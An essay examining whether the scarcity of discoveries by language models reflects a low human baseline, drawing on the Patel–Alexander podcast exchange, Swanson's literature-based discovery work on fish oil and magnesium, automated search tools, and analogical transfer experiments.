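# Whether the puzzle of missing machine discoveries rests on a poor human baseline

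## Patel's question and the reply that people cannot do it either

A discovery by connection is a new, correct and useful result reached mainly by combining published knowledge from separate fields. Large language models look well suited to this because they are trained on a large share of everything people have written. Yet for some years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, hardly anyone could name a discovery that a model had made this way. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why. One reply, from the essayist Scott Alexander, is that people can't make discoveries this way either. If that is right, the missing discoveries are weak evidence of any defect in models.

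The premise "not one discovery" no longer holds in December 2026. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) lists three problems from well-known mathematical collections that AI helped resolve that year, including the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. The unit distance problem in geometry was resolved in the same year. It is still fair to ask what the absence of discoveries showed while it lasted, and how often models now succeed compared with people who try the same things. Both questions need a standard of comparison, and the reply that people cannot do it either is a claim about how high that standard is.

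### What Patel asked

Patel put the question to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023. He said that models had "basically the entire corpus of human knowledge memorized" but had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. If "even a moderately intelligent person" had memorised that much, he argued, they would notice that one thing causes a symptom, that another thing causes the same symptom, and that a cure follows. When Patel returned to the question in 2025, he replaced this hypothetical example with a real one, the observation that a lack of magnesium has an effect on the brain resembling a migraine.

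The first part of Patel's question described the current state of things, and a single counterexample could refute it. The comparison with a person is harder to assess because nobody has ever memorized the whole written record. We don't know what such a person would notice, and counting the discoveries scientists have made can't tell us directly. Patel assumed that insight is limited mainly by a lack of facts, and that an ordinary mind with enough of them would have the insights.

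Amodei agreed that models had made no big scientific discoveries, though he said they showed an ordinary sort of creativity and drew the kind of new connections an ordinary person would. He thought their level of skill was still too low. Patel had argued that so much knowledge should give models an edge even at modest skill, and Amodei said he had no real answer to that. He thought the edge was most likely to appear in biology, because progress there depends on knowing many things, whereas in physics someone has to think up a formula. He said models were "on the cusp" of putting what they knew together. The clearest cases since then have come from mathematics, where knowing many facts is supposed to matter less.

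In February 2025, the economics blog Marginal Revolution repeated the question in a post titled *Dwarkesh's Question*. The post's author recalled joking in 2023 that models had made such discoveries and nobody had asked for them. The author found that less clear by 2025, and added that Patel had reported receiving no good answer.

### The exchange with Alexander

Alexander repeated his earlier answer to the question in April 2025 on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, where he appeared with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and his co-author on the forecast AI 2027. Alexander said that humans can't do this either, and gave the example of "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", which all go back to an old root meaning something like luck or occurrence. Every fluent speaker knows these words, but almost nobody notices the connection until they read about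 it in an etymological dictionary, and then it seems obvious.

No person has a model's memory in general, but nearly everyone has one for the everyday vocabulary of their native language. So the four words are a small test of the case Patel imagined, in which someone has memorised all the relevant material and could make the connection unprompted. People mostly don't make it, which is some evidence that memory was never the main obstacle.

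Alexander's etymology example has limits. Speakers gain nothing by spotting the root of "hapless", so they aren't looking for it, whereas a doctor with a patient in pain has every reason to look. It also matters a great deal which people Alexander has in mind. The general public notices almost none of the links in his four words, but a small group of people, professional etymologists, found the links that are now in the dictionary.

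Alexander then distinguished figuring out a connection from checking one. A listener who hears that the four words share a root only has to check the idea, and finds it plausible at once. Coming up with it unprompted is harder. Even checking takes care, he added, because etymology has many false friends, words that look related but aren't. ("Isle" comes from Latin and "island" from Old English, and "island" has a silent s because people confused the two.) The distinction helps explain why Patel's question is so compelling. Anyone who reads about magnesium and migraine is only checking the link, finds that easy, and may well suppose that discovering it would have been easy too.

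Patel did not accept that people can't do it. His counterexample was the archaeologist David Anthony, who combined historical linguistics with archaeology in *The Horse, the Wheel, and Language* to work out where and when people spoke Proto-Indo-European, the lost parent of most languages of Europe and northern India. Discover's *Chariot Racers of the Steppes* sets out the argument. Languages as far apart as Celtic and Sanskrit have related words for wheel, axle and wagon, which go back to the parent language. Its speakers must therefore have known wheeled vehicles, which archaeologists say were invented after 3500 BC. So the speakers were still one community at about that time. A rival theory, in which the languages spread out of Anatolia, has the speakers scattered across Eurasia too early.

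Languages of the World's *‘Wheel’ Vocabulary Puts a Spoke in Bouckaert et al.’s Wheel* points out that basic words such as "I" and "mother" exist everywhere and so can't show where a language was once spoken, while words for vehicles can tie it to a place and a period, in this case to the steppe. Patel added that about a decade after Anthony's argument, genetic evidence pointed to the Yamnaya, a people of that same steppe.

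This is a real discovery by connection. Combining the shared vocabulary with the dated wagons gives both a language and a date, which neither gives alone. It is a less clear example of one person noticing something, however. A reviewer of the book remarked that Anthony was not the first to place the homeland in that region, and credited him instead for the mass of evidence. Patel had refuted the claim that people can't make such discoveries, but not the claim that they seldom do, because even a dozen cases would not show how often people make them.

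Alexander replied that Anthony was a genius who had thought about the matter for years and had probably at some point heard a few Indian words and a few European words close together, not an omniscient reasoner drawing conclusions from a complete memory. He thought discovery in general came from "having good heuristics and throwing them at things" until one happens to work. He compared this to a chess engine, which has too many possible moves to examine and needs rules of thumb to pick out the ones worth considering. Human rules of thumb, he said, are so good that most of what reaches conscious thought is at least the kind of thing that could be true. An AI agent could in principle go through every combination of words, note the pairs that sound alike and look for clusters among them, but he expected there to be too many combinations for it to handle.

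By this point the two agreed more than they seemed to. Patel had already said that people, like models, lack logical omniscience, meaning knowledge of everything that follows from what they know, because there are too many combinations to consider. He wanted to know why the failure shouldn't count against models when a person with far fewer facts had succeeded. Alexander's answer is a partial concession, because if discoveries depend on heuristics, and Anthony had them, then the models of early 2025 lacked something that good scholars have. That explains the missing discoveries, but it doesn't show that models were doing as well as people.

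Kokotajlo offered explanations that do not depend on a human baseline. He said that hardly anyone had seriously built systems to make models search for connections, that larger models might notice more, and that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, gives little incentive to make such connections. Patel closed by using his own argument as a reason to expect discoveries from future models. If a lack of general intelligence is all that keeps models from exploiting their memory, a model that acquires it will have an advantage no human has ever had, and it should make many discoveries even if humans make few. Kokotajlo agreed that the AI 2027 forecast had barely taken this into account.

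### Zero insights and tens of millions of users

Two months before that conversation, Cole Wyeth wrote on an online forum about AI that, despite all they had memorised, models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Abram Demski, another writer on the forum, quoted the sentence and asked readers for exceptions, offering a rumour as the first. According to the rumour, a chemist could not get one step of a synthesis to work and had searched the internet without success. A language model then plausibly explained the problem and suggested a modified setup, which fixed it. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it must be published somewhere, but further searches using the details of the idea found nothing. Demski concluded only that the number of insights was more than zero, and asked whether anyone could confirm the story.

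People who replied disagreed about what counted as a discovery. One reader proposed FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of computer programs and an evolutionary search kept the best. A few of the programs built a cap set, which is a collection of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. It had 512 points in eight dimensions, a new result on a problem mathematicians already cared about. Another reader dismissed FunSearch as a marginal case because the model had generated programs as one part of a larger system. Wyeth's own standard was "conceptual knowledge production", and he said a proof of any open conjecture would meet it, provided nobody had constructed the conjecture for that purpose.

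That proviso is useful. RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), whose author also knew of no new conceptual discovery by a language model, points out that it is not hard to produce correct new results by chaining together a few well-known facts. Interesting and important results are harder to produce, and researchers judge interest partly by taste and fashion. People can therefore disagree about whether a result is "useful", as the definition of discovery by connection requires. There is much less room for disagreement when a model solves a problem that people had already posed and failed to solve.

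The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen posed the puzzle without Patel's imaginary polymath. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern wrote that breakthroughs are extremely rare by definition, but that tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously since November 2022, so at least some examples ought to have turned up. This version is stronger because it accounts for the rarity of human discovery. A small chance of a breakthrough per user can still add up to a substantial one across so many users. The weakness is in counting all of those users, since someone who wants a cover letter has not asked the model to look for anything. Gwern makes a similar point, writing that models answer the prompt they receive and do not sample random facts in the hope of finding something interesting.

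Gwern suspects that people do something like that all the time. The essay admits "I don't know" how, but illustrates what the mechanism might be with a background process in which the brain draws two facts from memory, thinks about them briefly, and passes the result to consciousness if it is interesting. Almost every pair is useless, but the process can still be useful because recognising a good combination is easier than producing one. This is the same distinction Alexander makes between checking and figuring out. Gwern estimated that imitating the process with a language model would cost up to twenty times as much as ordinary use, a price few customers would pay for an occasional insight.

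### Three claims in one objection

The objection that Patel's question rests on a poor human baseline contains at least three separate claims, and people who make it often shift between them.

1. People seldom make discoveries by connection.
2. Few easy connections are waiting for anyone to make them.
3. Models do no worse than comparable experts.

The first claim is about human history, and it can be true while the second is false. Suppose specialists read only their own journals. There could then be thousands of useful links between fields that people seldom find, because hardly anyone reads both literatures. The literature would be full of low-hanging fruit, meaning connections that could be made from existing knowledge and need little further work once somebody notices them.

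The second claim can also be true while the first is false. If scholars quickly connect each new finding with what other fields know, they make such discoveries often, which leaves few to be made at any given time. The supply also need not run out for good. Gwern cites a simple model by the economist Charles Jones in which people take the easiest combinations first, yet innovation continues because each success adds something new to combine.

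The third claim is about how models perform relative to people, and the other two do not settle it. Models may do worse than people even if people do badly, or equally well even if people do well. Even if very few easy connections exist, one group may find most of them and the other none. Alexander's four words support the first claim, at least for ordinary speakers, but have no bearing on the third, because nobody in the exchange reported how a model does on the same test.

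The lack of machine discoveries from 2023 to 2025 means something different under each of the three possibilities. If there were few easy connections to find, it means very little. If there were many and people overlooked them, then models with the relevant facts in memory overlooked them too, which is worth explaining even if people share the weakness. If experts who tried were succeeding where models that tried were failing, Patel's complaint stands, however rare the successes.

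### Counting discoveries

Testing any of this requires specifying a comparison group, the people against whom models are judged. The human baseline is the rate at which that group makes discoveries by connection. The group might be all scientists, the specialists on one problem, or a few unusually broad readers. The choice can decide the result before anyone collects data, as the case of the etymologists shows. Patel's moderately intelligent person with a complete memory belongs to none of these groups.

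An attempt is one serious try, by a person or a model, at a stated problem or pair of fields. The success rate is the number of correct new results divided by the number of attempts. FunSearch's success rate on the cap set problem is tiny if each of its millions of programs counts as an attempt, but 100% if the whole search counts as one. Human work also involves many failed tries, though fewer of them are recorded. One reader who answered Demski described how mathematicians look for a new idea. They think up five ways of generalising something, reject four as trivial or wrong, find that the fifth fails too, and keep an odd trick they met along the way. They don't publish the four they rejected. Counting the whole effort as one attempt, for both people and machines, avoids comparing a machine's complete record with only the published part of a human's.

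The number of discoveries itself breaks down into four factors:

discoveries = pairs examined × share of pairs holding a real connection × chance of recognising it × chance of following it up

A pair is two pieces of knowledge from separate fields. The second factor is the share of examined pairs that have a real connection, so it is higher for a searcher who is good at choosing promising pairs than for one who picks at random. Recognising a connection means looking at both pieces and seeing that they fit. Following it up covers everything after that, from the calculation, proof or clinical trial to getting the result to people who can use it. The equation holds for any searcher because each factor is a fraction of what remains after the previous one. It leaves out false alarms, such as "isle" and "island", which add no discoveries but take time that could have been spent on other pairs.

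Patel and Alexander were arguing about different factors. Patel's question rests on the idea that knowing all the facts amounts to having looked at all the pairs, which is the first factor. But a million facts form about 500 billion pairs, and someone who considered one pair every second for sixteen hours a day would need some 24,000 years. A model is faster, but storing two facts in the same network is not the same as considering them together. Alexander's heuristics work on the second factor, by steering attention to pairs that might hold something. His four words also illustrate a failure to look, since speakers know "happy" and "perhaps" well but never put them side by side.

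A model could make more discoveries than a scholar even if it made far fewer per pair examined. Suppose, using invented figures, that one pair in 10,000 holds a real connection. A widely read scholar who examines 1,000 pairs a year, recognises half of the real connections and follows up a fifth of those would make 0.01 discoveries a year, or one in a century. A model that examines a million pairs of the same quality in a year and recognises one real connection in a hundred would make 0.1 discoveries a year if someone followed up a tenth of those. That is ten times the scholar's total, with a yield per pair a hundred times lower.

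## Swanson's medical hypotheses and the searches modelled on them

The link between magnesium and migraine, the real example Patel used in 2025, most likely comes from the work of Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. Swanson fits Patel's argument less well than the example suggests. He used library databases to search for links between fields whose researchers did not read each other's work, and read the papers when a pair looked promising. He did not notice the link in medical literature he had already memorised. He was also not a physician, which Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, finds remarkable.

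Swanson and his collaborators published a series of these hypotheses, so their work gives a rough idea of what people achieve when they deliberately try to make discoveries by connecting existing findings. Other researchers then spent decades automating the search, and their results bear on how many connections remain to be found.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Swanson was looking for what he called undiscovered public knowledge, meaning conclusions that anyone could draw from published findings but that nobody has drawn, because the findings sit in the journals of different specialties. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996), Swanson and his main collaborator, the medical researcher Neil Smalheiser, explain why they expected a lot of it. Scientists cope with a growing literature by splitting into specialties small enough for one person to follow, and the number of possible links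 between specialties grows much faster than the number of specialties. Doubling the specialties from one thousand to two thousand raises the number of pairs from about 500,000 to about two million.

The simplest kind of undiscovered link has three terms. One group of papers reports that A affects B, a second group reports that B affects C, and no paper connects A with C. Someone who read both groups could guess that A affects C. The guess can easily be wrong, since A may change B too little to matter, or may change it only in healthy people. Swanson and Smalheiser treat such a guess as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

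In Swanson's first example, from 1986, C was Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold or under emotional stress. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, reconstructs the reasoning. A few reports described the blood of Raynaud's patients as unusually viscous and its red cells as stiff, which made these properties a possible B. Papers that never mentioned Raynaud's reported that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Fish oil might therefore help Raynaud's patients.

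Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on how fish oil affects the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help in Raynaud's, and found that the two groups almost never cited each other. He deliberately looked for literatures that do not cite each other and that no third paper cites together, because he thought a link between them had probably gone unnoticed.

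A citation search can only show that a link was missing from print. Swanson and Smalheiser concede that there is no way to know whether someone had thought of it but never published it. A rheumatologist who had wondered about fish oil, or suggested it to a few patients, would leave no trace in the literature. Counts of unnoticed links therefore make people look somewhat less observant than they are.

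The step-by-step procedure used to describe the fish oil case came after the discovery. Aamot (2014), in *Literature-based discovery for Oceanographic climate science*, reports from Swanson and Smalheiser's later account that Swanson came across both the link and the three-term pattern by accident, then searched for more cases of the pattern.

Swanson's own health may have guided him too. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text*, an essay on the history of the field, notes that he had Raynaud's and frequent migraines. Following earlier critics, it concludes that his procedure is better understood as a way of gathering support for a hunch than as an objective method of discovery. This is partly fair. An ailment explains why he started from a particular disease, but not how he got from migraine to magnesium. Still, a patient who has read about his own condition for years has a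 sense of which ideas are worth checking, much like the heuristics Alexander credited to David Anthony.

### Eleven links between magnesium and migraine

Swanson searched deliberately for his second example. Clarivate's *Linking literatures* (1994), an essay by Eugene Garfield, the founder of the company that produced the main citation index, describes two stages. In the first, the searcher starts from a disease (C) without a known cause or cure and finds candidates for B among the subheadings that often appear with it in Medline, the large index of medical papers. The searcher then looks for titles about anything that influences B, which gives candidates for A. In the second stage, the searcher uses the citation index to check whether the literatures on A and C are already connected, and drops the pair if they are.

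Swanson applied this approach to migraine and arrived at magnesium. In *A Second Example of Mutually Isolated Medical Literatures*, Swanson (1989) describes drawing eleven pairs of findings from 65 articles on migraine and 63 on magnesium. Each pair matches a statement about migraine with a closely related one about magnesium, and each fits the idea that a lack of magnesium helps to cause migraine.

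The first pair concerns spreading depression, a wave of suppressed electrical activity that moves across the surface of the brain. Researchers suspected that it plays a part in the early phase of a migraine attack, and magnesium can inhibit it. This is probably the effect Patel had in mind. Another pair concerns epilepsy. Some papers had associated epilepsy with migraine, and others used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy.

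In another pair, people with a tense, competitive "type A" personality seemed prone to migraine, and stress can deplete magnesium. Migraine involves changes in how tightly blood vessels contract, which magnesium also affects. Drugs that block calcium from entering cells prevent some migraines, and magnesium is a natural calcium blocker. Platelets, the cells that start clotting, clump together too readily in migraine patients, and magnesium reduces clumping. The remaining five pairs involve serotonin, prostaglandins, inflammation, a pain-signalling molecule called substance P, and a shortage of oxygen in the brain.

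Eleven links make a stronger case than one, but they are not independent evidence. Calcium helps control both blood vessel contraction and platelet clumping, so several of the links may reflect the single fact that magnesium opposes calcium. Any two large medical literatures will also share many intermediate terms. A proper test would compare eleven with the number of links that an equally thorough reader could find between migraine and another substance, such as zinc.

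B. M. Altura connected magnesium with migraine in a 1985 paper, three years before Swanson's main article on the subject. The paper, published in the journal *Magnesium*, discussed the mineral's calcium-blocking properties, and its title included the phrase "implications for antimigraine actions". Calcium blocking is one of Swanson's eleven links, and Altura had already drawn the conclusion about migraine from it. Swanson described the two literatures as isolated "with a few exceptions". He added the other links and argued that together the links made magnesium deficiency worth testing as a cause of migraine.

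The earlier paper makes Swanson's achievement smaller but strengthens the case that people can make such connections. At least two people made this one within about three years, without needing anything like a complete memory of medicine. One was a magnesium specialist who knew something about migraine drugs, and the other was an outsider with a search method.

### How the hypotheses fared

A clinical trial soon tested the fish oil hypothesis. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients to twelve capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, with neither patients nor doctors knowing which. They cooled the patients' hands in water baths and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

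The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease. In this group, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of eleven patients on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil. The paper reports a p-value of 0.05 for that difference. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for such small counts, gives about 0.16, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in six if fish oil had no effect. The measurements of time and blood pressure are stronger evidence, but they still come from one small trial with a positive result in only one subgroup.

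Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, presented the trial as support for his method. The trial does support his hypothesis, but it is unclear whether the hypothesis prompted the trial. DiGiacomo and colleagues say they tried fish oil because it improves the response of blood vessels to a shortage of blood, a reason that overlaps with Swanson's argument about viscosity but is not the same. They first reported results in April 1988, less than two years after his article came out. They may have taken the idea from him, or rheumatologists may have been arriving at it anyway, in which case his search was a year or two ahead of the specialists.

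Magnesium attracted much more research, but the results were less clear. Garfield counted at least eight groups with confirming reports by 1994, and Swanson and Smalheiser put the number above twelve in 1996. Both totals combine groups that gave patients magnesium and saw improvement with groups that found low magnesium in people with migraine. *Low brain magnesium in migraine* (1989), for example, used magnetic resonance to measure the brain during attacks and found low magnesium. The hypothesis predicts this, but the attack itself might lower the level.

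Two placebo-controlled trials of magnesium for migraine, both from 1996, had conflicting results. Peikert and colleagues gave 81 patients 600 milligrams of magnesium a day or a placebo for twelve weeks. In the last four weeks, attacks were 41.6% less frequent than before treatment in the magnesium group and 15.8% less frequent in the placebo group. Pfaffenrath and colleagues used a different magnesium salt and counted the patients whose attacks became at least 50% milder or shorter. They stopped the trial because, in an interim analysis of 69 patients, ten in each group had improved that much.

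American neurologists rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine in their guidelines, according to *More magnesium, fewer migraines* (2019), a headache clinic's blog post by a doctor who has done research on the subject. The doctor attributes the weak trial results to the trials' design, arguing that up to half of migraine patients lack magnesium and that trials which gave supplements to everyone included many people who could not benefit. If half the patients respond and half cannot, the average effect is half as large, and a trial needs about four times as many people to detect it. A 1995 pilot study reported relief from intravenous magnesium in patients with low levels. Even so, more than thirty years after Swanson's article, the best-known discovery of this kind was a treatment whose effect was modest and uncertain.

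Swanson and Smalheiser list seven examples from their first ten years:

| Year | Proposed link | What had followed by 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Fish oil may help people with Raynaud's | A small clinical trial reported a benefit |
| 1988 | Magnesium deficiency may contribute to migraine | More than twelve groups reported low magnesium or improvement with supplements |
| 1990 | Arginine taken by mouth may raise levels of somatomedin C, a hormone involved in growth | Medical researchers proposed a trial |
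| 1994 | Magnesium in the diet may affect neurological disease | The pair called for research |
| 1995 | Indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, may worsen thinking in Alzheimer's patients | The pair alerted neuroscientists |
| 1995 | Antioxidant activity may explain why women on oestrogen have less Alzheimer's disease | The pair called for research |
| 1996 | Phospholipases, a family of enzymes, may help to regulate sleep | The pair suggested experiments |

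At that point, evidence from patients supported only the first two. For the two hypotheses about Alzheimer's disease, researchers already knew that the drug or hormone was linked to the disease, and Swanson and Smalheiser added a new route between them. That leaves five new pairings, including the two with support.

At least two more hypotheses belong on the list. Bekhuis includes one about viruses as potential weapons. In 2006 Swanson also suggested that endurance athletes run a higher risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, with inflammation as the link. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text* counts this hypothesis, along with those on fish oil and magnesium, as confirmed by later clinical trials. "Trials" must be a loose term, since researchers don't randomly assign people to decades of running. Swanson again had a personal stake, as he ran all his life and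 had the condition himself.

By a generous count, then, three of nine or more hypotheses found support. Over the twenty years from 1986 to 2006, people who specialised in looking for such hypotheses produced about one every two years and one success every seven. The success rate per attempt must be lower than a third, because the published list leaves out the pairs that Swanson looked into and dropped. However, several of the remaining hypotheses did not fail. For arginine, for instance, the list includes a proposal for a trial but no report of one.

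### What the automated searches found

Literature-based discovery is the deliberate search for unnoticed links between separate bodies of published research. Swanson's early searches required reading hundreds of papers, so he and Smalheiser wrote a program, Arrowsmith, to do part of the work. The user names two literatures, and the program collects the titles of their papers from Medline and lists the words that occur in both, leaving out about 5,000 words too common to be useful. It then shows the titles that share a word side by side. A second function takes only a disease and suggests candidates for the other literature. The user still has to decide whether a shared word points to a real argument. Swanson and Smalheiser thought this took a high level of subject expertise, and they designed the software to assist people instead of replacing them.

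Later systems replaced title words with standard medical terms, or extracted whole statements such as "drug X inhibits enzyme Y". The number of new hypotheses stayed small. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and two colleagues, all practitioners, reviewed the field for the OECD. They counted roughly 25 specific hypotheses from the main research groups and a few others, and reported that "some" had passed experimental tests. They also found 1,928 publications on literature-based discovery up to October 2021, or about 77 for each hypothesis.

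The ratio is so low partly because most of those publications were not attempts at discovery. According to Smalheiser and colleagues, computer scientists and information specialists did most of the research, and they mainly studied methods, such as whether to take linking terms from titles, abstracts or full texts. They usually tested a new method by checking whether it could find Swanson's own examples again.

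The fish oil case is an attractive test because it already has an accepted answer, while a new medical hypothesis may take years and a clinical trial to check. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* describes a typical system, which searches the literature from before 1986 for a path between Raynaud's and fish oil. It also tries migraine with magnesium and Alzheimer's with indomethacin. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* measures progress by fish oil's position in a ranked list of candidates for Raynaud's. That position improved from 141st to 45th as the researchers filtered out unhelpful terms and changed the ranking rule.

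Aamot objects that Swanson never meant his examples as a standard, and that success on one task with a known answer reveals little about other tasks. Such a test can easily mislead. For example, a system from 2001 rediscovered the link between migraine and magnesium, but its language software had been reading "mg", the abbreviation for milligram, as magnesium. Medical papers often mention milligrams, so magnesium looked far better connected than it was.

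Without this kind of tuning, Swanson's discoveries do not stand out. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, ranked everything connected to Raynaud's by the number of intermediate terms it shared with the disease. Fish oil came 1,025th. In the same ranking for migraine, magnesium came 166th. Under a more refined statistical measure, fish oil fell to 1,512th and magnesium to 458th. The lists included connections that doctors already knew about, so not every item above fish oil was a rival hypothesis. Wren also cautions against treating Swanson's answers as the correct ones. Still, someone working down the list from the top would have had a lot to read before reaching fish oil.

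Wren and colleagues identified the underlying difficulty in another paper from the same year, which Aamot summarises. Nearly every medical concept connects to nearly every other within a few steps, so chains from A to B to C are extremely common and finding one proves very little. The hard part is choosing which chains deserve attention.

Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt used a better test in their 2009 evaluation, which Aamot also describes. They divided Medline at a cut-off date, ran several methods on only the earlier part, and checked whether the suggested pairs appeared together in any later paper. With the most precise method, 8.8% of them did, and the method found about 54% of the new pairs. A broader method found 88% of the new pairs, but only 2.3% of the pairs it suggested appeared together later.

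Those percentages measure how well a program predicts what researchers will write about next, not whether it makes discoveries. Two terms can appear in the same paper without any new finding that links them, which inflates the scores, but the test also counts a good suggestion as a mistake if nobody has followed it up. A program could score well while proposing only what people were about to try anyway.

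The same doubt applies to the best-known result outside medicine. In 2019 Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a simple language-processing method on 3.3 million abstracts from materials science and used it to look for thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. The method represents each word as a list of numbers derived from the words that appear near it. Materials whose numbers resembled those for "thermoelectric" became candidates, even if no paper had described them that way. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text* reports that, in tests on past years, the top 50 candidates were on average eight times as likely as a randomly chosen material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. They were three times as likely as materials whose simulated electronic structure already made them plausible.

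Later measurements confirmed the thermoelectric properties of three of the top five candidates from the 2009 data, so the method had found real connections before they appeared in print. Researchers also found them without the method, within about ten years. In this field, at least, people seem to find many of the good connections eventually, but slowly.

### Few connections or few tests

This approach has reached its largest scale in drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing medicines. Smalheiser and colleagues trace the basic strategy of drug repurposing to literature-based discovery. One version compares a disease's effect on gene activity with each drug's effect, and favours drugs whose effect is the opposite of the disease's. Researchers no longer have to pick a disease first. The American non-profit Every Cure, for example, uses machine learning to score a few thousand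 existing drugs against more than ten thousand diseases, or tens of millions of pairs.

A programme like that can test only a tiny fraction of its drug-disease pairs in patients. In an invented but plausible example, scoring 3,000 drugs against 10,000 diseases gives 30 million pairs. Experts read about the 3,000 pairs with the highest scores, judge 300 of them promising and find the money to test 20, of which five turn out to work. The yield is one confirmed use for every six million pairs scored.

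We can infer almost nothing from that figure about how many treatments there are to find, because supplies that differ a hundredfold could produce the same yield. If one pair in 10,000 contains a real treatment, there are 3,000 in all, and the programme has found five of them because its yield was limited by the number of trials. If there are only 30, but the scoring is good enough to rank some of them at the top, the programme could still confirm five from 20 trials.

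Testing further down the list would show whether real treatments are plentiful or number only 30. If they are plentiful, the next 200 trials should succeed at a rate not far below that of the first 20. If there are only 30, successes must soon become rare, because at most 25 are left to find. Literature-based discovery has produced about 25 specific hypotheses in more than three decades, and only some have been tested, so there is no long series of trials in which the success rate could have fallen.

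The way the field worked suggests that few connections were tested. Its researchers mostly published in places that doctors and biologists don't read. Biomedical students don't learn to search for hypotheses systematically, and Smalheiser and colleagues could not point to any tool for doing so that scientists use every day. Under those conditions, we would expect a low yield even if the literature were full of good connections, so the field's small output is not evidence that few easy connections remain to be found.

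Swanson argued in 1989 that, with science so fragmented, undiscovered connections "cannot be uncommon". His two successful examples show that such connections exist, but not how common they are, especially since he found the first by accident and may have had personal reasons for choosing both diseases. Altura's paper and the thermoelectric materials also suggest that specialists find some of the better connections unaided, which would leave fewer to be discovered.

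Another reason to doubt that there are many easy discoveries is the trade-off Smalheiser and colleagues describe between how surprising a hypothesis is and how likely it is to be true. If the steroid dexamethasone helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids may well help too, but any doctor can see that, so it would hardly count as a discovery. Connections further from what people already know would be more valuable if true, but they turn out to be false more often. A program can produce any number of suggestions that are likely to be true, or any number that are surprising, but suggestions that are both are much harder to find.

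The trials show how much work remains after even a good hypothesis. It took a controlled trial to find tentative support for fish oil in one group of patients. Testing magnesium took more than a dozen research groups and several trials, two of which contradicted each other. That is too much work for either of Swanson's most celebrated discoveries to count as an easy one. If a model had proposed both in 2023, neither would have counted as a discovery until somebody had tested it in patients.

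## Experiments on whether people connect two things they know

Psychologists have tested a small version of Patel's assumption that someone who knows enough facts will notice the connections between them. They teach someone the solution to one problem, pose a second problem that has the same solution in a different setting, and see whether the person applies what they learned from the first. Solving a problem this way is called analogical transfer.

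Transfer experiments set people a somewhat different task from Swanson's. He could look for terms that two literatures share, whereas the two problems in a transfer experiment have the same structure but hardly any words in common. People who fail to connect those problems might still do better with a pair like magnesium and migraine.

### The tumour and the fortress

Much of this research uses a problem that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would affect neither. The task is to find a way to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue. The intended answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong enough to destroy tissue only where they meet.

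Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, first gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Roads lead out from the fortress like the spokes of a wheel, and the ruler has mined them so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all reach the fortress at the same time.

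Without any story, four of 50 students solved the tumour problem. Of 47 who could reread the fortress story and knew it might help, 76% came up with at least the main idea of aiming rays from several directions. The share fell to 49% when the story matched the problem less closely, with the general splitting up his troops to stage an impressive parade instead of an attack.

Gick and Holyoak then concealed the connection. Students memorised the fortress story for what they believed was a memory test, then tried the tumour problem. In one experiment they also memorised two irrelevant stories, and only some heard that one of the stories might help. In another they memorised the fortress story alone, tried the problem, and then got the hint if they had not thought of using the story.

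| What the students had | Students | Solved the tumour problem |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Fortress story to reread, with a hint | 47 | 76% |
| Fortress story memorised with two others, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Fortress story memorised with two others, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| Fortress story memorised alone, before the hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 students, after the hint | 17 | 76% |

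The 20% figure probably overstates how many students made the connection. It represents three of the fifteen students, but two of them gave incomplete solutions and reported that they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one made the connection. Students without a hint remembered the story as well as those with one, recalling an average of about 34 of its 43 details compared with 32, so forgetting does not explain the failures.

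Pedone (2001) explains that if more people solve the problem before the hint than in a group that never read the story, some of them must have both remembered the story and used it. Those who succeed only after the hint were able to use the story but had not thought of it. The gap between results before and after the hint therefore measures failures to notice the connection. In the experiment with one memorised story, Gick and Holyoak also tested 20 students who began the problem before reading the story. Excluding two who solved the problem before reading it, 26 students in the two groups found the solution, and 12 of them, nearly half, needed the hint.

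Of the four factors that determine the number of discoveries, the hint mainly increases the number of relevant pairs people examine. Gick and Holyoak point out that a student who knows one of three stories is relevant can try each in turn, which would be impractical with everything in memory. These students had a problem to solve, unlike the speakers in Alexander's word-origin example, but most still missed the connection when the relevant story was one of three.

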